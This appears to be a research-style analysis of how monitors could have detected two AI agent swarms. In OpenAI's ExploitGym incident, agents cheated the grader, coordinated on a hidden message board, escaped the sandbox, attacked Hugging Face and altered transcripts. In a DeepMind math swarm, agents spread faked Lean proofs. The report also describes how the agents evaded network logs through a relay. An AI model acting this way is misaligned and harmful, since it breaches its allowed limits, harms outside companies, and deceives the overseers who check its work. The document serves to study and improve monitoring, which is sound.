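The cache held about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of them, or 6%, were board traffic, and OpenAI gave METR only these. METR examined the other 18.8 million together with an OpenAI researcher. In a random sample of them, over 90% related to agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, mostly by trying to reach outside web pages or to pass data through the server. METR's impression was that under 5% looked like ordinary use, which is at most 940,000 entries and less than the board traffic. A detector trained on this record would have learned to treat cheating as normal, and messages between agents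 as a small, regular part of the server's activity.

These shares come from a sample that an AI model selected, and they cover the whole period up to 19 July, so the early days may have been cleaner. Even so, an operator would have had less than two days of possibly clean traffic to record. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and the first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. Three hours later, agents had reached an outside website. Many evaluations were paused when the server came online, so it was doing much less than usual. A detector trained on those two days would probably have raised alarms as soon as the evaluations restarted, and staff would have had good reason to blame the restart.

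A better baseline here is a list of what agents are permitted to do. Isolated agents should make no outside connections, and agents that install packages should create few directories or none. Because this baseline does not rely on recorded traffic, an intruder cannot shift it by being active during the recording. However, someone has to keep the list accurate across thousands of different tasks, some of which need unusual requests.

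### Who wrote to whom

A communication graph needs a sender and a recipient for each link. On this board, every agent could read every message in a single directory listing. If each reading counted as a link, nearly every agent would be linked to every other, and the graph would have almost no structure.

METR found 24,778 messages that named their sender or recipient, more than a third of the total. The true number is probably higher, because METR counted a message only if it began with one of the words that agents used in replies and also contained "to" or "from". Extracting the names requires the text of the messages, but it can be done by mechanical matching, without interpreting them.

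Such matching was easy because the agents began each message with the letters "zz". They apparently did this because their usual tool listed the cache in reverse alphabetical order, which put these entries at the top. Many messages then had a label such as ASK, ANSWER or HOLD. Using fixed text patterns, METR could sort about 93% of all board entries, including the pieces of files, by type. Agents with no earlier contact need conventions like these to coordinate, and the conventions also help anyone monitoring them. However, a monitor on 8 July would not have known the conventions yet, whereas METR had the whole record when it worked out its patterns. Agents that wanted to hide from people could also choose less obvious conventions. METR found only rare, weak signs that these agents wanted to do so, since they were concerned with the automated grader.

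The size of the board's listing was another signal. By the evening of 9 July, the listing that agents had to fetch to check for new messages had reached 14 megabytes. Dozens of sandboxes repeatedly downloading it would stand out in a log of request sizes. An observer could use that pattern to link the sandboxes in a coordination network without reading any messages, including those of agents that read the board but had not posted. OpenAI later used a similar shortcut to select 1,196 transcripts for METR, searching for the board's address followed by "zz".

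To escape the long listing, agents began creating personal mailboxes, which were directories where others could leave messages for one agent. The first was created on 9 July and stayed empty. About five hours later, another agent seems to have invented the idea independently, and others copied it. By the end of 13 July, agents had left 19,504 messages in mailboxes. Because a mailbox's address includes the recipient, the link between agents is visible in the metadata.

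An observer who knew who received each message would have seen a hub quite early. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newly arrived agent that had the same task and a much larger allowance, and that agent became the board's main coordinator. By 13:00, about 40 hours before the first data disclosure, it had given other agents 31 assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% across all its active periods.

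The coordinator's influence extended beyond its own messages, because agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. An agent's degree counts only its direct contacts, so measuring this kind of influence requires tracing assignments from one agent to the next.

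The falling share shows the risk of relying on the biggest hub to find an attack's leaders. The coordinator of 9 July was not a main leader of the attack. It sent some assignments related to Hugging Face, apparently found nothing it could use there, and did not pursue it further. Other agents began directing the attack on 11 July, when it was already under way. One of them, JAN183411, became a leading coordinator after being the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Detecting the hub early would have shown that isolated agents were forming an organisation, but would not have identified the agents that directed the attack two days later.

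Names were not entirely reliable either, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents responded by signing messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had posted public keys by the end of that day. METR could trace nearly every message to the agent that wrote it, but only because it had the transcripts. To do the same without them, a monitor on the server would have needed to record which sandbox sent each request.

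### From a fifth of the agents to nine-tenths

On the morning of 10 July, agents found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Some agents spent the rest of the day trying to get into private datasets. About 20% of the agents on the board were already involved early on 11 July, when one of them found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data. Participation climbed rapidly from 06:00, and more agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00 than in any other hour. When the attack started, 533 agents had already spent four hours or more on the board, and more than 90% of them took part.

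This was the clearest change in any of the statistics. It came after the first harm, but responding to it could still have limited the damage, because agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07, about ten hours after the climb began, and reached the most sensitive systems later. The 20% was a more useful warning of the first disclosure than the 90%. METR counted agents as participants if they did anything clearly in aid of the attack, including searching for credentials, so a monitor using the same definition could have detected the early group forming on 10 July.

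The percentage also depends on knowing which agents to count. Ninety percent of 533 is 480 agents. If 10,000 agents were running, those 480 were less than 5% of them, and a metric computed over all 10,000 would have risen by under four percentage points. The large jump appears only among the board's users, so an operator has to find the board first. The directory count or the repeated downloads of the listing could have identified those users.

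Topics also converged. In the early hours, most messages were about solving the assigned tasks. From the evening of 9 July, more than a day before the disclosure, most activity went into the projects for deceiving the grader. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of messages and files concerned Hugging Face. The shift to deceiving the grader was therefore the useful warning, even though the activity was not yet about an outside company.

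Both the participation figure and the topics require automated classification of content. To measure participation, METR's AI analysts searched whole transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which gave them far more information than the board's traffic alone. To identify topics, they classified each message together with what its writer and readers were doing at the time. The list of 56 topics was drawn up with hindsight. A monitor running on 9 July might have had a category for tampering with the grader, but probably not one for Hugging Face.

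| Signal | Visible from | Access needed | Time before the first data disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach an outside website | 00:06, 8 July | Metadata | 77 hours |
| First directory created | 16:01, 8 July | Metadata | 61 hours |
| Volume alarm on new directories | 02:00, 9 July, at the latest | Metadata | 51 hours |
| Coordinator has given 31 assignments | 13:00, 9 July | Aggregate content classification | 40 hours |
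| Credentials posted to the board | 09:41, 10 July | Reading the message | 19 hours |
| Participation climbs steeply | 06:00, 11 July | Aggregate content classification | None |

OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The directory count could have given about two days' warning. The two methods are hard to compare because nobody has published a false-alarm rate for either. An alert from a reasoning monitor would also have shown what the agents were doing, while staff alerted by the directory count would have had to find that out themselves. OpenAI plans to add volume-based detection to its approved network connections alongside the reasoning monitors.

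Metadata might have partly substituted for the participation figure. An agent has to contact Hugging Face to attack it, so a log of destinations could show hundreds of supposedly isolated agents contacting the same site. From 9 July, agents partly defeated this method by taking over a computer that someone else rented from the cloud company Modal and sending requests through it. The log would then have shown many agents using the same relay, which is suspicious, but not which site they were attacking.

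### How well the record holds up

The transcripts recorded when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place. METR estimated the times in between from moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. To test the method, the investigators hid known times and tried to recover them. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but stretches with many known times were overrepresented in the test, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to show that participation rose over the morning of 11 July, but they are weak evidence of which of two agents changed course first if they did so minutes apart.

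The AI analysts are a bigger concern. Most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the incident. METR noticed that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and suspects that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. An analyst also left a large amount of data out of an early draft of one chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

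Some of the counts depend more on these analysts than others. The message totals and the 24,778 named recipients come from fixed text patterns, which another investigator could check. The totals are still inconsistent, since METR gives about 63,000 messages in one place, but its categories for 7 to 13 July add up to about 70,000. The topic shares are less reliable because they come from a second dataset of about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages. METR believes that number is too high, partly because it includes posts that agents tried and failed to make. The coordinator's 20%, 10% and 5% combine two ways of recognising an assignment, and METR calls them uncertain.

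Agents had also altered some of the transcripts, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 contain false records of what a command did. All the cases METR found were small and fairly obvious tests. It saw no successful attempt to delete earlier entries, but it could not rule out better-hidden changes.

Traffic logs have an advantage here because the server writes them rather than the agents, but they lose it if the agents gain control of the server. The agents gained administrator access to the server on 13 July and penetrated OpenAI's systems more deeply on 19 July. OpenAI copied the cache the next day. METR considers it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way, but an operator who wants to rely on such logs should still send them to a separate system as they are written.

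The investigators' first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. With the final set, they could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server. Some agents also exchanged files on outside services, which a monitor confined to the server would have missed.

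### Which agents joined

The board attracted a skewed selection of agents, because an agent that can do its task has little reason to search the package server for help. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 (22% of the total) that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers think that 30% to 40% of all the tasks cannot be done in the intended way.

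OpenAI had given some agents far larger reasoning allowances than its customers can buy, and agents with larger allowances, which could work for longer, were also more likely to end up on the board. Part of the reason may be that an agent running for three days has more chances to come across a directory listing than one running for three hours. Persistence probably contributed too, since OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up on a task and tended to turn to less acceptable methods as they went on.

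An operator knows both of these facts before any agent sends a message, so OpenAI could have listed the agents with an unsolved task and a large allowance on 7 July and monitored them as a group. This would help with the denominator problem and require only the assignment records. The more direct remedy is to remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to report them. OpenAI tries to fix faulty training tasks but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to catch them all.

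The choice of model probably mattered as well, but the published figures don't show how much. Of the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI selected by searching for the board, 1,074 came from the highly persistent internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the internal model's agents were more likely to join or just more numerous without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

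### What survives the objection to "civilizations"

After the reports appeared, some commentators described OpenAI's message boards as a succession of secret AI civilizations. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, objected that an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and then carries it out. He first explained the swarm as a standard technique for splitting a long task into smaller ones, but on 1 September he accepted in a correction that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent agents.

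For monitoring, the most important point in that correction is that the agents were independent, so the normal number of messages between them was zero. Messages would have been expected if one program had created all the agents to share a task.

Newport's other main argument still applies. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at an action, and its dramatic tone may come from science fiction in the training data. Excited remarks about finding other agents are therefore poor evidence of excitement or a plot. He also notes that the model had reportedly been tuned for cooperation, which makes the messages less surprising. OpenAI confirms that it trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration between agents. The joint activity was still emergent in that no operator had assigned it.

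Rao takes a position between the two camps in an AI-assisted essay, arguing that the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some degree organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. Rao also warns that the story passed from the agents to AI analysts, then to human investigators and commentators, and that each of them could have added drama. This is a reasonable description of the evidence. The attack grew out of a mistaken belief about a grader, and the board's organisation often worked badly. In one case an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing, and went ahead.

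Doubts about what the agents' reasoning meant hardly affect the metadata signals, which show when directories appeared, which sandboxes created them, and that agents obtained data from Hugging Face. The count of named recipients is nearly as reliable. The participation figure is fairly reliable where it is based on actions, such as using a stolen credential, and less so where a classifier relied on what an agent wrote about its intentions.

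The claim that the agents formed a hierarchy is the least secure, because a message can be labelled an assignment without anyone obeying it. METR's analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour and looked in their writing for reasons to join. They found an interest in the grader in 97 cases, and a direct assignment or a division of labour in only 25. If that is roughly right, most agents converged because they had read the same news on a shared board and saw the same opportunity in it. An observer on 11 July who applied Stanley's rule that synchronised change is the strongest sign of central direction would then have drawn the wrong conclusion.

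The evidence for this is written reasoning, so Newport's objection applies to it too. An investigator could check it independently by using the traffic to see whether each agent received a message naming it shortly before it turned to Hugging Face. If few agents had received one, disabling the coordinators would probably not have stopped the attack, and OpenAI would have had to close the board.

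## How Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed the July intrusion

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing where they came from. OpenAI had launched them, but its security tools raised no alert until 19 July, and that alert concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The message board did not trigger the alarm in either case.

### Correlating weak signals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face collects security telemetry, which is records of what its machines do, such as starting programs and opening connections. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real signals in this telemetry from the daily noise. The intrusion was detected by correlating several of these signals.

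A single signal is usually weak. The security company Miggo gives the example of a worker (a program that processes uploaded datasets) starting a command shell. Intruders who take over a worker often do this, but healthy workers also do it all the time.

Correlating events can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that in any given hour a healthy worker has a 1 in 50 chance of starting an unusual shell, a 1 in 200 chance of requesting cloud credentials, and a 1 in 500 chance of creating a process with special privileges. With 1,000 workers, an alarm on unusual shells alone would average 20 false alarms an hour. If the three events are independent, an alarm that requires all three from the same worker in the same hour would go off falsely about once in seven months. The real rate would be higher, because one software update can cause all three.

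This kind of detection uses records of what programs do, possibly including the commands they run, but not the messages agents send one another. It also gave Hugging Face a limited picture of the group. The company's first notice described a single agent framework working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to "the agent". METR, however, counted about 700 agents in the attack. Much of their activity passed through one hijacked sandbox at Modal, so Hugging Face could detect an intrusion but could not tell that hundreds of separately launched agents had organised themselves.

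### An alert that paged nobody

In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale writes that the system correlated the signals correctly but did not page the on-call team because it did not rate the alert as critical enough. Miggo gives the same account. The technology company noze instead concludes in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that correlation was the missing step. Hatagale and Miggo are probably right, since Hugging Face credits correlation with finding the intrusion in its own notice.

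None of the three gives a time for the alert or the first human response. Agents first obtained confidential data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the last recovered action dates from 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That span of about 58 hours fits the company's "roughly two and a half days", quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Mexico Business News reports in *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* that the agents were inside for about three days before detection, but if that period began when they first obtained confidential data, detection would have come after the security team cut network access.

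The time lost because nobody was paged depends on when the alert came. If it came when agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July, a responder would have had about six and a half hours before a stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several groups of servers, and almost 33 hours before they downloaded source code. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

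### The quiet day before the surge

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's technical timeline, reconstructs about 17,600 actions, which the company's analysts grouped into about 6,280 clusters averaging almost three actions each. The daily counts reported by noze add up to 17,613, the same total as in Hugging Face's online replay of the attack.

| Date | Main activity | Actions | Actions per hour |
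|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | Escape from OpenAI's sandbox; setting up remote control | 3,779 | 175 |
| 10 July | Reconnaissance | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | Break-in and spread through Hugging Face's servers | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | Internal network; use of stolen credentials | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | Copying data out; clean-up | 1,130 | 79 |

Activity fell by 70% on 10 July and then rose almost sevenfold. The total for 13 July is five actions lower than the total for 10 July, but it covers only 14 hours. Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, so the most important preparation for the break-in hardly affected the count.

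With 9 July as the normal level, the cumulative-sum rule has an average of 3,779, an allowance of 31 and a threshold of 246. If an observer had been able to count these actions live and total them each midnight, the sum would have stayed at zero on 10 July and triggered an alarm at the end of 11 July, more than 19 hours after the first data disclosure. A rule that requires two consecutive days above 2,000 actions, to reduce false alarms, would have triggered a day later because the quiet day interrupts the sequence. That alarm would have come at the end of 12 July, about 14 hours before the lockout.

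If the normal number of such actions is zero, the quiet day does not delay the alarm. The total for 9 July is then enough to trigger it almost 29 hours before the disclosure. Hourly totals would also shorten the delay, whatever the normal number.

Hugging Face could not have applied these rules at the time. It reconstructed the actions from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from the Modal sandbox while stopping the attack, and then compared them with its platform records. Much of the activity on 9 July was not directed at Hugging Face, so its live telemetry would have shown a different curve.

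### Failures, timing and unreadable content

A count of all actions also gives little idea of which ones matter. Hatagale reports that 56 actions, about 0.3% of the total, moved data out. Most of the others failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026).

Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* treats the agents' failed attempts as a signal. Over several days, Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts to make its servers send requests on the agents' behalf, and nobody reacted. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising the priority of blocked attempts when their number jumps, and comparing login failures with the usual error rate. Neither rule requires message content. Miggo is less optimistic about this kind of alerting because an agent can produce more suspicious events than a team can review. That objection applies more strongly to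 queueing every failure for review than to counting failures and raising a single alarm. Both companies sell security products, and neither gives a false-alarm rate for its approach.

The timing of requests was another signal. OpenAI describes a control program that agents installed on compromised workers. It fetched a file of new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds, a rate of 17,280 requests a day from each worker. Dataset workers have good reason to contact datasets, so the destination would not have stood out, but few ordinary jobs would fetch the same file at such a regular interval for hours.

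Such a pattern is especially useful when the content is unreadable. The agents split, compressed and encrypted the data they stored. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually found. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to decode the rest, after commercial models had refused to analyse attack code.

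Hatagale suggests testing detectors by replaying the recorded attack and noting which action first triggers an alarm, then checking whether the same detector reacts to a legitimate data-processing job. This would measure both speed and false alarms. But it would cover only one attack, and a detector tuned to that recording could do much worse on the next.

### OpenAI's alert of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, which are requests such as obtaining a credential or checking what an account may do. The calls were linked to Artifactory's roles, which are sets of permissions that a service can use. The tool could detect the unusual calls from the account and the type of request, without reading any messages.

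The alert came more than eight days after the first disclosure at Hugging Face and almost six days after the lockout there. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's network had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, so without that activity OpenAI might have learned of its own role only from Hugging Face. Earlier, on the morning of 13 July, agents had forged an administrator credential for Artifactory and used it to query eight administrator-only functions. The tool seems to have missed this, since OpenAI's chronology lists no alert that day.

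The alert came two hours and 40 minutes before agents stole credentials at 14:43 and used them to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. At 15:59 the agents took control of the machine that Artifactory ran on. Responders did not begin stopping the evaluations until 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and Willison recounts that OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in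 its own investigation.

Two companies can link their investigations by matching credentials, accounts and addresses, without reading what the agents wrote. If Hugging Face already had the Artifactory address on 17 July, it and OpenAI could have done so that day, two days before the agents took over OpenAI's research cluster.

This time OpenAI also acted against the communication channel and the agents. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that had carried message-board traffic and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

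### Would reading the agents' reasoning have been faster?

OpenAI says the monitors it now uses to check agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before Hugging Face was breached. Before the incident, it had such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One noted that its task had been an exploit challenge and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." The agents were also trying to fool an automated grader rather than people.

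It is also difficult to check, because OpenAI doesn't give the time of the hypothetical page, the activity that would have triggered it, or how many other pages the same settings would have produced. If the deployed system includes the tuning that OpenAI did with hindsight, OpenAI tested the system on the same case it had used for tuning.

False alarms could be a particular problem in ExploitGym, where agents are supposed to write about breaking into software. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100, it pages staff 200 times.

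Metadata could have given an earlier warning, 77 hours before the first data disclosure, when agents made Artifactory fetch a page from a public bug tracker. Artifactory had permission to download packages from the internet, so a monitor that watched only the sandboxes' own connections would have missed this. Checking Artifactory's requests against a list of permitted package sites would have caught it, and OpenAI could have drawn up that list before the incident. The alarm on new directories is a less convincing comparison. It has the same weakness as OpenAI's claim, since few people would have thought to count directories before agents started using them as messages.

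An earlier alert is not necessarily more effective. In late June, responders who already knew about the first message board let the evaluation continue, and they might have dismissed a report of one odd web request even more easily. An agent's description of a plan to attack another company would have been much harder to ignore. The most efficient approach is probably to use a metadata alarm to choose which agents' reasoning to examine, so that the content monitor has fewer harmless transcripts to flag by mistake.

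### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI plans to use more signals and set firmer rules for acting on them. It is adding volumetric detection, which looks for unusual amounts of traffic, to the outside connections it still permits. This may catch large data transfers, but not necessarily messages that stay on an internal server.

OpenAI is also setting up a "common monitoring baseline", a consistent minimum of monitoring for identities, networks and administrative systems in every research environment. "Baseline" here does not mean a record of normal activity, although an operator needs consistent monitoring to build one.

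OpenAI's new escalation triggers will set a severity level and a response for each listed behaviour. They cover unauthorised coordination between agents, so they would have applied to the message board that staff saw in May.

For the most severe alerts from the reasoning monitors, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. On 19 July, this rule would have stopped the runs by about 13:00, well before agents read the 956 secrets, but only if it also covered alerts from security tools. OpenAI describes the rule as part of its reasoning-monitor system, and that day's alert came from a security tool.

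Responders also need a way to carry out a decision quickly. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, and is working on automatic termination for when nobody answers a page. Halting by type suits a swarm spread over many separate runs because responders can act without first identifying every participant.

The plan does not mention a communication graph or any population-level metric, so detecting unauthorised coordination will depend mainly on a monitor finding evidence in an agent's reasoning or actions, or on an employee noticing it. That would probably have worked in July, when the agents wrote about the swarm by name, but it could miss agents that converge on a target without mentioning one another.

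## Google DeepMind's 100-agent mathematics swarm: cheating that spread in minutes

In a swarm that Google DeepMind ran in 2026, one agent found a way to pass off false mathematical proofs as real ones, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" all its remaining problems. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took two and a half days to get from their first test directory to Hugging Face's data. Paglieri and five DeepMind colleagues describe the DeepMind run in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which they posted on 3 September 2026, according to the technology site tbreak.

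DeepMind had told these agents to collaborate and given them the means, so they needed no unsanctioned channel. Any contact between OpenAI's isolated agents was suspicious, but in DeepMind's swarm a monitor would have had to detect a change within legitimate traffic.

### From 37 real proofs to 34 false ones

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the design. All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own isolated environment and with its own mathematical persona. They had to prove 71 conjectures written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unproved conjectures (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). Agents could post on a public bulletin board, send direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every solution the grader accepted.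 The instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit, but only the grader enforced this.

The run started at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the swarm had genuinely solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then discovered that the grader did not properly check whether a problem's meaning had changed. An agent could keep the text of a conjecture but redefine its symbols so that it became trivially true. By 12:43 the swarm had used this flaw to "solve" the other 34 problems.

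The cheating spread mostly through the library. Agents browsing for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Agents also shared the method in messages, but only later. Each problem was locked to whoever solved it first, so honest agents saw the supply of problems shrink while they worked.

Of the 100 agents, nine dismissed the rule and cheated. Five refused at first and then joined in, some because cheating peers had gone unpunished and some because they kept losing problems to cheaters. One wrote that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff." Another 24 objected to the cheating, and the remaining 62 never noticed it and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

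Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 14 (37%) cheated themselves. The Next Web's headline figure of 14% understates how persuasive the false proofs were, since most agents never saw what was happening. A population-level metric computed over agents would also have been a poor guide, because only 14% of the agents produced false proofs, yet those proofs made up 48% of all accepted solutions by the end.

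Controlled experiments support the view that agents cheated in large part because they saw the grader accept cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Some agents saw a record of teammates' submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid changed only the label on the same cheat, agents copied it far more often if it was marked accepted.

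The gap between 94% and 37% may come mostly from the choice of model. Vaid's main experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the same situation. A monitor's estimate of how fast cheating spreads therefore has to be set for the model in use.

### Which signals moved, and in what order

The obvious statistic to track is the number of accepted solutions, which averaged 39 an hour before the flaw was found and 76 an hour during the sweep. That increase is surprisingly small for a swarm that had just started to "prove" open conjectures at will, because the agents had already solved the easy problems so quickly.

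The first 57 minutes can serve as the baseline for the cumulative-sum rule. Five-minute totals in that period average 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1.8 if solutions arrive at random, so the settings from the ten-agent example become k = 0.9 and h = 7.2. If the 34 false proofs arrived at an even pace, the alarm would sound after 20 minutes, when 25 of them were already in the library. If their number grew from one to 34 by doubling at a steady rate, the alarm would sound after 25 minutes, with 26 in the library. Neither The Next Web nor Clark reports when each proof was accepted, so the true curve could differ somewhat from both.

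A better baseline would account for problem difficulty. Agents usually finish easy problems first, so a swarm that wasn't cheating should have slowed down after the first hour. For open conjectures, the expected number of solutions in any five minutes is practically zero, so the first accepted solution would justify an alarm. This check needs only the problem's name, the grader's verdict and a list of open problems.

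Such successes can be real. According to the podcast episode *How a Crowd of Anonymous AI Agents Broke a 40-Year Math Record* (2026), agents talking on a forum raised the number of spheres known to fit around a central sphere in eleven dimensions from 593 to 604. But that was one problem, and it took about two months. Apparent solutions to several unrelated open problems within minutes of one another are a much stronger sign of a broken grader than any single success.

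The length of the solutions was another clue. Many of the false proofs were a single line long, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), a French summary of an MIT Technology Review report. The problems the swarm claimed to have solved included the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. One-line proofs are normal for easy exercises, so a monitor would have to compare length with difficulty here too.

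Library reads probably changed next, since agents had to open a false proof before they could copy its method. The total number of reads may not have changed much, because agents were meant to use the library all the time, but reads should have become concentrated on a few recent additions. Reads can also reveal influence that message counts miss. In an experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 332 of 420 agents read a message from a rule-breaking teammate, but they wrote only 11 posts across 140 teams.

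Submissions would have become more similar as agents reused the method. tbreak mentions that cheating agents shared templates, which would make their files easy to match. But text matching is not always reliable. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied passages would have found nothing.

Message volume is the least reliable of these signals because much of it probably came from the objectors. A cheating agent could read a file and submit a false proof without messaging anyone. The agents that sent direct warnings and posted on the public board were mostly honest. An observer looking for new hubs in the communication graph might have mistaken the objectors for the conspirators.

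| Signal, in probable order | Reported or inferred | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems accepted | Outcome reported; time of the first one inferred | Metadata and a list of open problems |
| Very short solutions | Reported, without a count | Metadata |
| Reads concentrated on false proofs | Inferred from the way the method spread | Metadata |
| Similar submissions | Inferred from the reuse of the method | Automated comparison of content |
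| More messages and public warnings | Warnings reported; volume inferred | Metadata |
| Complaints to the organisers | Complaints reported; number and times inferred | Metadata to count them; reading to learn the reason |
| Alarm on acceptances per five minutes | Calculated from reported totals | Metadata |

The first two signals appeared with the false proofs. The order of the others is uncertain, and the cheating spread so quickly that they could have overlapped almost completely.

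### Complaints nobody was reading

DeepMind had also given the agents a private feedback tool for reporting bugs and grievances. Several objectors used it to explain the flaw, ask that cheaters lose their credit, or propose repairs. The agents believed they were contacting the organisers, but nobody monitored the tool during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards.

The agents' reports were probably the most informative signal in the swarm for a monitor. The agent prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a local test, declined to use it, posted a warning and filed a report that named the method. Anyone who opened that report would have known what was wrong without reconstructing it from traffic. If all 24 objectors and all five late cheaters had filed one report each, a person could have read them all in under 15 minutes at 30 seconds per report.

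Monitoring complaints also wastes little effort on false alarms. When someone looking for coordinated cheating finds a complaint about an honest mistake in a grader instead, the complaint still identifies a fault that needs fixing. Some of the cheating agents also filed technical reports, so a complaint does not show whether its sender is cheating, but that hardly matters if the purpose is to find the flaw.

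The weakness is that agents may not complain, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a swarm is behaving well. The 62 agents that didn't notice the cheating couldn't report it, and a faster or subtler exploit could leave even more of them unaware. Whether agents report cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while the other models often copied the cheat. tbreak writes that Paglieri and colleagues contrast their swarm with recent cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels with little dissent.

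One objector, prover-phi, suspected that the open problems had been planted to test alignment. The Next Web calls this guess correct, but also reports that the researchers meant only to study collaboration. Agents that suspect a test, rightly or wrongly, may complain more than they would in ordinary work. The same split between cheaters and objectors recurred in independent runs, so it was at least not a fluke of one swarm.

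By the time the objectors warned other agents, their warnings had little chance of working. In Vaid's team-chat test, 82% of agents cheated after a warning when the record had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% after the same warning when the record did not label the cheat. DeepMind's objectors learned of the false proofs from a library that contained only accepted work, so every warning came after acceptance. They also could not remove a false proof or dispute a claim.

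DeepMind has since tested what happens when agents can act on their objections. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, with more than 200 simulations of 100 agents on the same number of problems. Most agents used newer Gemini 4 models. Without tools for reviewing work and imposing sanctions, 44% to 50% of all proofs were false, close to the 48% of the first run. With them, the swarm retracted every false proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent.

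This failed when dishonest agents formed a bloc of about half the swarm, took over the juries and used them to remove honest agents. An operator counting accusations or expulsions would then have seen plenty of activity aimed at the wrong agents. Independent juries resisted takeovers better, which is a reason to also send complaints to someone outside the swarm.

### How often a monitor would have to check

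An hourly check would have had a 45% chance of falling within the 27 minutes. Even if it had, many of the false proofs would already have been in the library.

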